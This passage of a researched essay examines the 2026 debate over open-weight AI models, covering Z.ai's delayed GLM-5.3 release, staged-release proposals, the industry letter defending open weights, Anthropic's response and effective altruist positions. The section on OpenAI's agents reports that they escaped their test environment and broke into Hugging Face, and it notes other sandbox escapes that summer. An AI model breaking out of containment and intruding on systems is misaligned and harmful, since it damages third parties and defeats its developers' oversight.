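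By 6 October nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought this weakened the case for banning them. Later that month researchers disclosed the PHP flaws and several others, and he reconsidered. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise, though he thought specialists rushing to fix the flaws "seems like the system working".

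What happened in October is weak evidence about open weights in particular, because Calif's researchers had found the PHP flaw with a closed model. The quiet September is also weak evidence, because a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines leaves no record with Z.ai, and investigators may never learn which model, if any, an attacker used. Axios reported in August that researchers had caught somebody using open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. But an open-source agent can still rely on a closed model, so even that case doesn't show that the attacker used a model with published weights.

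### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The best-known AI break-in of the summer came from a closed company, OpenAI. It was testing agents on ExploitGym, one of the tests in Z.ai's table, when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed in July that it had tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

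An investigator has to ask how an attack worked, what the intruder's code does and where it may have gone next. An attacker asks many of the same questions, and a filter that checks only the wording can't reliably tell the two apart. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks and listed its failure to refuse any of them as a weakness. Its lack of refusals probably made it useful to Hugging Face, and it was capable enough for the job despite being months behind the best closed models.

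Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had an interest in telling this story. Still, a defender did need help urgently and could get it only from a model with public weights. The case also contradicts a simple version of the argument for closed models, in which the danger comes from strangers with downloaded copies. OpenAI had complete control over who used its agents and still failed to contain them, so keeping the weights secret does not protect outsiders from the developer's own mistakes.

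Open models can cause such accidents too. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a series of escapes from test environments that summer, some reported by OpenAI and Anthropic and others by independent researchers. When a company runs the model, though, the victim at least knows whom to hold responsible. Artzi notes that Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI. Hugging Face would have had nobody to contact if an unknown person had been running a downloaded model.

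Closed companies could solve part of the problem by approving defenders before an emergency. OpenAI had made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive by June. But approval is slow, and a company can't easily predict who will come under attack. In this case, Hugging Face would also have been asking OpenAI for permission to investigate it.

### Waiting until society is ready

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and looked for misuse after each one. The staged release proposed for models like GLM-5.3 is instead meant to give society time to build defences. This idea goes back to *Thoughts on open source AI* (Marks 2023), a November post by the AI safety researcher Sam Marks. He thought that many people in his community vaguely wanted to ban the open release of powerful models, and that this was naive. He argued that any fixed level of ability will eventually be harmless because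 defences improve too, and he doubted that publishing GPT-5 would still be a catastrophic risk in 2100.

He modelled his plan on coordinated disclosure. Before publishing a model, a developer would have to:

1. test what new harm people could do with it, including after retraining it and combining it with other tools;
2. disclose those dangers to the government or to the people they threaten;
3. help to put defences in place, for example better filters for fraudulent email or compulsory screening of DNA orders;
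4. publish the weights once the defences worked.

Marks thought the first step would turn up nothing serious for Llama 2, so Meta could go ahead at once. If a model could explain how to destroy the world in a way nobody could prevent, its developer would never reach the fourth step. The plan would be strict if people worried about misuse were right about the dangers and lenient if open-source advocates were. He also hoped that arguing about a specific, demonstrated ability would cause less bad feeling than arguing about openness in general.

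A security researcher who reports a flaw sets a deadline for fixing it, but under Marks's plan the developer could not, and would have to wait ten years if a defence took that long. He recognised that other organisations might then delay forever at the developer's expense, and suggested that the government fine them. One reader objected that the plan would in practice ban open models like Llama 2, even when they were far behind the frontier. The reader wrote that nobody can prove that a model enables no new harm, that small developers couldn't afford to try, and that no one would have a reason to certify that society was ready.

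Marks endorsed only about half of his own argument. He worried most that testers would miss things that millions of users would later discover. A model that was safe at release might also become dangerous a few months later, if somebody combined it with a newer one.

In July 2024 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, took up the idea in a thread copied to the Effective Altruism Forum. He started from a strong presumption in favour of open source, which had driven technical progress for decades and helped safety research. He wrote that open models would ideally stay a year or two behind the frontier, and he thought they already did. If they caught up, he would require a period in which defenders could use a new model before its weights were released. Unlike Marks, he wanted a period of fixed length, because he expected red tape and special interests to prolong an open-ended one.

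Both proposals relied on a long lag. In Marks's example, open models were always two years behind, so a much stronger closed model could watch for attacks. *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (Beren, 2023), published that month, also defended open models, but explicitly on the condition that they trailed the leading laboratories "by a significant margin". UK AISI put the lag for hacking in 2026 at four to seven months. By Ngo's standard, a compulsory waiting period had therefore become worth considering.

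### What two weeks or six months would give defenders

Z.ai's delay was closer to Ngo's plan than to Marks's. The company chose the length of the delay itself, announced it in advance, and published the weights on schedule without showing that anybody's defences were ready.

The PHP flaws give some idea of what defenders could do during such a delay. Calif took 12 days from starting its audit to reporting the flaws, and the maintainers took another ten weeks to publish a fix. If attackers had received an equally good model two weeks after Calif did, the maintainers would have known about the flaws but would have been about ten weeks from fixing them. With a six-month delay, website owners would have had around 14 weeks to install the fix before attackers had the model. The PHP repair was unusually difficult, but Project Zero's figures show that ordinary ones take weeks too.

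A longer delay has diminishing returns, because some owners never update. Suppose a fix appears after ten weeks, a share *f* of owners will eventually install it, and half of those who haven't yet done so install it every six weeks. After *t* weeks, where *t* is at least ten, the share of systems still exposed is

(1 − f) + f × 0.5^((t − 10)/6).

Cisco's researchers thought that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get the patch, so let *f* be 0.5. After two weeks no fix exists and every system is exposed. The exposed share falls to about 58% after 26 weeks and just over 50% after a year, so the first six months protect about 42% of systems and the next six only about 8%. The six-week rate is invented, but any steady rate gives the same pattern. Marks's condition that society be ready before release might never be met for PHP, unless somebody replaced the abandoned servers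 or took them offline.

Two weeks is still long enough for partners to scan the most important programs and report the worst flaws, for governments to test the model, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, and for large hosting companies to prepare to install patches quickly. It is too short to deal with the thousands of flaws that Z.ai's models found, because volunteers maintain much of the affected software and someone has to check each report.

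Defenders had about 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai's delay accounted for the last two weeks and the lag for the rest. Glasswing's partners could use the whole period. A small company outside the programme benefited only if a partner fixed software it used, and it then had to keep up with the patches. During a compulsory six-month delay, somebody would again have to choose who got early access, and those left out would be exposed to anyone who already had a comparable model. The former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos warned in June that Chinese developers might well have very good models they had not shown anyone.

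A long delay would also hurt an open developer far more than a short one. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 after two months. At that pace, holding each model back for six months would leave its newest public weights about three versions behind its latest model, and many customers would go to a rival that didn't wait. Z.ai could accept a two-week delay voluntarily, but a six-month delay would probably require a rule that also bound its competitors in China and elsewhere.

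Even a rule that everyone obeyed would work only where defenders can use the time to fix something. Ngo expected AI to help people invent new weapons of mass destruction. He doubted that defence would keep up in the long run, because nobody can patch the human body as they can patch a server.

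## The open-weights letter and where effective altruists stand, 2026

In July 2026, American officials began to consider restrictions on Chinese open models in response to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In the eleven days between the model's launch and the promised release of its weights, dozens of companies signed a letter defending open weights, but Anthropic declined to. Some of the letter's supporters suspected that effective altruists were behind the talk of a ban, but Scott Alexander looked for an AI safety organisation that had made a ban its main cause and found none. In August, Z.ai chose to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

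### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that K3 rattled Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models. Dean Ball, who had called SB 1047 a purgatory for open models and now worked at OpenAI, thought K3 was about as good at programming as the best public models of early 2026 (comments reposted in full by onusoz, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed, writing in *On Kimi K3* that its test scores probably overstated its ability, partly because Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort.

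Officials complained mainly about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could impose sanctions on foreign companies that used distillation to steal from American ones. He also wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, though Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that the government had not yet written detailed safety standards for American models. PPC Land dates the first reports of possible restrictions to about the same time. According to those reports, some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open models.

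It isn't clear how much distillation contributed to K3. Some officials thought Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5, but people who spoke to Techdirt (2026) doubted this because Fable 5 had been out only a short time and had been offline for part of that time. Mowshowitz called K3 "somewhat distilled". Ball did not think distillation could explain K3's performance, although his employer had been warning Washington about the practice.

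Ball expected the government to discourage Chinese models without banning them. Each agency could publish a vague warning, for example that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors, and banks and other regulated businesses would stop using the models. He said these warnings "needn't be that well justified". They might win customers for American companies, but criminals would ignore them.

### The letter

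On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia organised the letter, according to Techdirt. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X, which had more than 11 million views according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026).

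The signatories compared open weights with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. They argued that a start-up or a university could adapt a published model without paying to train one, that competition would lower prices, and that customers would not depend on a single supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. But they wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. They added that closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

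They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They defended distillation as an ordinary technique but accepted that the law should deal with companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models.

Hugging Face had just used an open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which gave the signatories a good example of a defender who needed one. The signatories' comparison with software is weaker, because a criminal who has downloaded a dangerous model won't replace it with a safer version. They also did not mention biological weapons, the misuse that people in and around effective altruism fear most.

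OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Days earlier, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models, though its spokesperson had also said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". The letter did not commit anyone to publish a model, and a company that opposes "premature" restrictions can still support restrictions later. Staying off the list was more awkward than signing, since journalists had written about the two companies' absence.

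The number of signatories had risen to 77 by 27 July. Microsoft's later copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists more than 250, but not Anthropic. The signatories include Amazon, SpaceX and EleutherAI, as well as companies such as Uber and Spotify that would benefit from cheaper AI.

### Amodei's answer

On 27 July Anthropic published a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models. He wrote that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but that legitimate businesses were unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

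Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. It could do this with a secret model, so he thought it didn't matter whether Chinese companies published theirs. His second fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would behave dangerously. Here he thought open weights might be riskier, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them as they can closed models. He proposed three measures.

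| Measure | What Amodei wants to prevent | Likely effect on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China | An authoritarian government overtaking the United States | The companies that publish the best open models would have less computing power |
| Crack down on distillation on an industrial scale | Chinese developers getting around the chip controls | They could no longer learn so cheaply from closed models |
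| Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed | Cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control | Regulators might block a model that failed |

Amodei agreed with the letter's signatories about competition and customers' independence. He disagreed that wide access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wrote that an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions. He admitted that the tests would work only if China took part, which he thought possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

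### Do the conditions amount to a ban?

Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, replied two days later. He paraphrased the statement as saying that Anthropic would leave open models legal but ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, the developer Xe Iaso (2026) more bluntly accused the company of asking for what "amounts to a ban".

Masnick's best argument was against a crackdown on distillation. If mandatory tests can catch a dangerous model, he wrote, it doesn't matter how the model became dangerous, so a crackdown would add nothing to safety and only hurt cheaper competitors. This is a good reply to Amodei's fear of misuse, but Amodei had proposed the crackdown mainly to keep China's government behind. The crackdown might also reduce misuse indirectly. If distillation helps open developers catch up, limiting it would give defenders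 more time with the best closed models before anyone published an equivalent. Anthropic would also have more time to sell its models without a cheap rival, so its commercial interest and the safety argument both support the crackdown.

Masnick also feared that testing would become a box-ticking exercise that only large companies could afford. Amodei wanted to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. But a start-up that built a leading open model would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

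Whether testing would amount to a ban depends on what regulators test. If they test what a customer can do with a model, a closed service might pass while an equally capable open model failed, as could have happened under SB 1047. The rule would then forbid open release, but only for models above some level of ability.

Iaso's charge was therefore too strong for most open models available in July, but may become accurate as models improve. Alexander noticed the same problem. Amodei supported open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Alexander found no answer to this in the statement, except an invitation to draw "the obvious conclusion". Amodei did mention research that might make open models safer, and wanted tests of whether it worked.

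Others took positions between Anthropic and its critics. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible, but warned that limits on access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, had signed the letter, told reporters in Congress that he was open to mandatory testing before release, though the "right version matters a lot", according to notes quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. Such testing is the measure that matters most for open models, and OpenAI's position on it was closer to Anthropic's than its signature suggested.

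### Alexander's case for waiting

In August, Alexander returned to the subject of his 2015 essay with *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. This time he was neutral. He thought it reasonable for supporters of open weights to suspect effective altruists and AI safety advocates, since nobody can permanently control a model that anyone can retrain. But most AI safety organisations had stayed quiet. A few had proposed policies that would rule out open weights, and treated this as collateral damage.

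He saw a large benefit in open weights. An AI on a company's servers is subject to the company's rules, and only a downloaded one truly belongs to its user. If people come to depend on AI for everything, he wrote, open weights could determine whether they live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

He then considered the danger that people will lose control of AI. He argued that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so hobbyists with open models aren't undermining a solution that large companies already have. Even if the companies find one, their best models should still be about six months ahead of open ones. During those months, safe closed models could warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare.

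Misuse worried him more, but he doubted that a campaign against it would succeed before anything had gone wrong. He pointed to the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face break-in. In his view, the public resists even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, then demands drastic action after it happens. He therefore thought people should use their political influence to push for early action only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

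AI takeover meets that condition, he wrote, because a hostile superintelligence would hide its plans until it was ready to win. Criminal hacking doesn't, because if criminals use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, governments will panic and ban the models long before the internet collapses. He thought the same was probably true of bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median non-state attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he expected even that to bring a ban.

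Finally, he thought that effective altruists would lose a fight against the companies behind the letter and use up their goodwill. He preferred to tell people "here is our honest prediction, but we take no action", and to save that goodwill for problems that can't wait. He would still support good policies that happened to hurt open weights, as long as their supporters admitted that effect. He predicted that the defenders of open weights would fail to prevent a first disaster, but thought they deserved the chance to try.

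Ryan Greenblatt had given similar advice in 2025 because he thought open weights might make an AI takeover less likely. Alexander relied on a forecast of how governments will behave, and did not claim that open weights might reduce the risk of a takeover.

Alexander also explained why he had changed his mind since OpenAI's founding. At the time, he and other critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They imagined that AI would consist of algorithms, so anyone who obtained them could run a leading laboratory. It turned out that people who download a model can use it, but can't improve it much without enormous numbers of chips. This is a good reason to abandon the scenario in his 2015 essay, in which a careless rival named Dr. Amoral needed only a published design and his own supercomputer. It is less relevant to bioterrorism, since a terrorist can use a model without improving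 it.

### How waiting could go wrong

Alexander named the strongest objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack during the period when AI makes attacks somewhat worse but not yet catastrophic. If attempts happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, and the period lasts T years, the chance of getting no warning is

e^(−λT).

If there is one attempt every two years on average and the dangerous period lasts two years, the chance of no warning is e^(−1), or about 37%. Alexander replied that AI would also make attempts more frequent. If it tripled the rate, the chance would fall to about 5%. But if the dangerous period lasted only six months, the chance would be about 47% even at the tripled rate. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that whether his answer holds depends on how quickly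 AI gets better at biology.

Alexander also assumes that attacks will get worse gradually. That may be true of anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person, so a slightly better attack kills slightly more people. A contagious virus is different, because an attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to make one kills nobody. Governments might see only failed attempts, or nothing at all, before a pandemic. His second answer, that hacking alone will frighten governments into acting, is more convincing because it doesn't depend on biological attacks getting worse gradually.

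But governments would have to know that an open model was responsible, and investigators may never find out which model an attacker used. Lambert mentions a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, but cautions that the industry was often hacked long before AI.

A ban would also come too late for models that people had already downloaded. Programmers could fix vulnerable software after a wave of hacking, which would gradually make the old models less dangerous, but anyone who had kept a model after a biological attack could use it again. Alexander's plan is therefore much safer for dealing with hacking than with biological attacks. He ended his case with "if this ends up destroying the world, sorry, I meant well", openly accepting some of this risk.

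Some defenders of open weights share Alexander's political forecast and dread it. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) wrote in November that a major hack with a popular Chinese open model was "a matter of when, not if". He feared that legislators would respond with sloppy laws that would concentrate power and damage safety research, with effects that would be hard to reverse. Alexander treats a panicked ban as a safety net, but by Lambert's reasoning it could do lasting harm, and a moderate rule written beforehand might be better for both sides.

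### Other positions in and around effective altruism

Some people in these circles are much more worried than Alexander. In March, Sophie Kim posted *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* on the Effective Altruism Forum to explain to policymakers who work on biological risks why these models are dangerous. A LessWrong post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, accused people in the industry of neglecting open models. It criticised Amodei for relying on guardrails such as the principles Anthropic trains into Claude, which offer little protection once users can retrain a model.

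Stephen Casper, who had led the review of unsolved problems in open-weight safety, took a middle position in a talk titled *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable*. He thought anyone serious about AI safety had to take open models seriously, and his main example was the sexual images of children that offenders were already making with them. Alexander's rule is hard to apply to this abuse because the disaster has already happened, as many separate cases, and it did not lead governments to ban open image models.

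danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argued on LessWrong in November that campaigners should aim at the leading companies. The greatest danger, in this view, is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. Current open models aren't capable enough to do this, and organisations outside the leading companies lack the computing power for it. The companies' internal models are far ahead and probably pulling further away. danielms therefore wanted the government to stop frontier development, and pointed to a bill in Congress to pause it. This would not require a ban on open weights.

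danielms works for a company that serves open models and said so. The argument about computing power is sound, and Alexander relied on the same fact to revise his own view. But the post was about losing control of AI, so it is a weaker answer to people who fear a homemade virus. A pause would also change the position of open models. If American companies stopped and others didn't, open developers could reach the old frontier within months, and the closed companies would lose the six-month lead on which Alexander relied. A pause that lasted would have to include Moonshot and Z.ai, whether or not they published their weights.

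### Do open weights slow AI down?

Many people who want faster progress in AI support open weights, but Ball thinks they are mistaken. In his post about Kimi K3, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage companies from investing in AI.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model and earns $200 million a month from it until somebody releases an equally good open model, after which it earns almost nothing. If the open model arrives after twelve months, the company has earned $2.4 billion. If it arrives after four months, the company has earned $800 million, less than it spent on training. Investors would then pay for fewer such models, or for cheaper ones.

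Ball went further, writing that if nobody can profit from leading models, the state will end up paying for them, a future he called "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape". He recalled that when he worked in government, people had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models and give them away. The letter's signatories also asked for public help with computing power, without saying how much, and presented open weights as a way to strengthen markets.

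Ball's comments drew sarcasm from onusoz, who reposted them with the remark that nothing slows progress like the open sharing of science. Both may be partly right, since published models reduce the reward for building the next leading model but save money for everyone who builds on them. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* agreed that open models were an economic weak point for the leading companies, but warned that many commentators had reasons to play down how good the open models were. It described Ball as personally supportive of open models, and he wrote that he might accept the release of a model as risky as K3.

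So far there is little sign that open models have slowed investment. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that businesses were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models, and investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. In November, Lambert wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much computing capacity that small hosting companies struggled to get chips. Nobody can observe whether the two companies would have bought even more without open competitors.

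If Ball is right, people who fear rapid progress have a reason to support open weights. Jake Gold (2026) drew that conclusion in *An open letter to Dario* in September, after Amodei had called for the industry to pace itself. Gold wanted a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offered to the public, because he thought this would slow them down. The law would not cover models that companies kept for themselves, so a company could avoid it by using its best model only for its own research. If recursive self-improvement happened, it would happen in that internal research. The public would then get the weights of weaker models and know less about the strongest ones.

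In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Simon Hedlin (2026) also argued for publishing model weights on safety grounds. Since most capable open models were Chinese and people would use them anyway, he wanted the United States to make developing safer ones a national priority. Safer American models could help honest users by giving them better defaults, but they would do little about criminals, who could keep using the Chinese ones.

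### Effective altruism and the AI companies

In November, the month Anthropic listed its shares, Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement was too entangled with the companies building AI and too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wanted people he called humanists to lead the opposition instead.

The movement does have ties to Anthropic, and some of the company's newly rich employees may become major donors. If this money determined what effective altruists thought, they would presumably campaign against open weights, which compete with Anthropic's products. Alexander saw no such campaign, and Greenblatt had advised against one. But Alexander wrote three months before the listing, and later donations could still change what organisations say.

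Williams's main charge concerned whether effective altruists would try to stop the AI industry, including Anthropic, and neutrality about open weights doesn't answer that either. An organisation could leave open models alone and still be too gentle with a company that employs its friends. A better test would be whether organisations with ties to Anthropic support measures that would cost the company a great deal, such as the pause danielms wanted.

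### Commercial motives on both sides

Lambert thinks Nvidia supports open models largely because it would rather sell chips to many customers than to a few dominant ones that could design their own. Amodei's first measure would also stop Nvidia from selling powerful chips to China. Nvidia and Anthropic therefore had a commercial dispute before either said anything about safety.

Other signatories had interests too. Cloud companies rent out the machines that run open models, and businesses that buy AI want lower prices. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, also signed the letter. Moonshot had a practical reason to publish, since it lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted K3. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the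 model on their own machines. Ball added that few people would pay a Chinese company for a model that was not the best available.

On the closed side, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to models that free ones could replace. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, repeated the warning about regulatory capture. Critics also found it odd for Anthropic to complain about copying, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

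Artzi complained in July that self-interest on all sides had taken over the discussion and kept it shallow. But it would be a mistake to dismiss arguments because of their proponents' motives, and so many parties have a stake that doing so would leave hardly anyone to listen to. It is more useful to look for statements that go against the speaker's interest. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models even though it would have helped his company, which makes him more believable on that point than on distillation. The letter's signatories admitted that nobody can recall published weights or easily trace modified copies, so both sides can safely treat that as common ground.

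### Huang's resignation and return

On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left its board, effective immediately. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). Huang was at the centre of a scandal about his private life, unrelated to the merits of open models.

Lambert called the resignation a major setback for open models in America. He wrote that Nvidia still had the same financial reasons to support them, but that Huang had been spending more on them than a cautious successor probably would. Huang had also been willing to use his influence to defend them. Lambert expected open models to need that defence, because candidates who wanted to regulate AI had attracted large donations, and many of those candidates believed open models were unsafe. Slashdot's *Jensen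 Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) summarised a similar report in the *Financial Times*, which said closed developers might gain.

Huang soon returned, and by 23 November AFP's *AI and spies* (2026) was describing him as Nvidia's "newly-reinstated boss". The forecasts of what would happen without him may never be tested, but American open models clearly depended heavily on one company and one man's enthusiasm. Supporters of open weights want to avoid dependence on a few companies, and Lambert thought the only lasting remedy was an American developer that published models as good as the best closed ones. Money alone might not produce one. Lambert quoted the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that most of the strongest researchers already worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The best recent Western open model, Inkling 2 Small from the start-up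 Thinking Machines, was still far behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.
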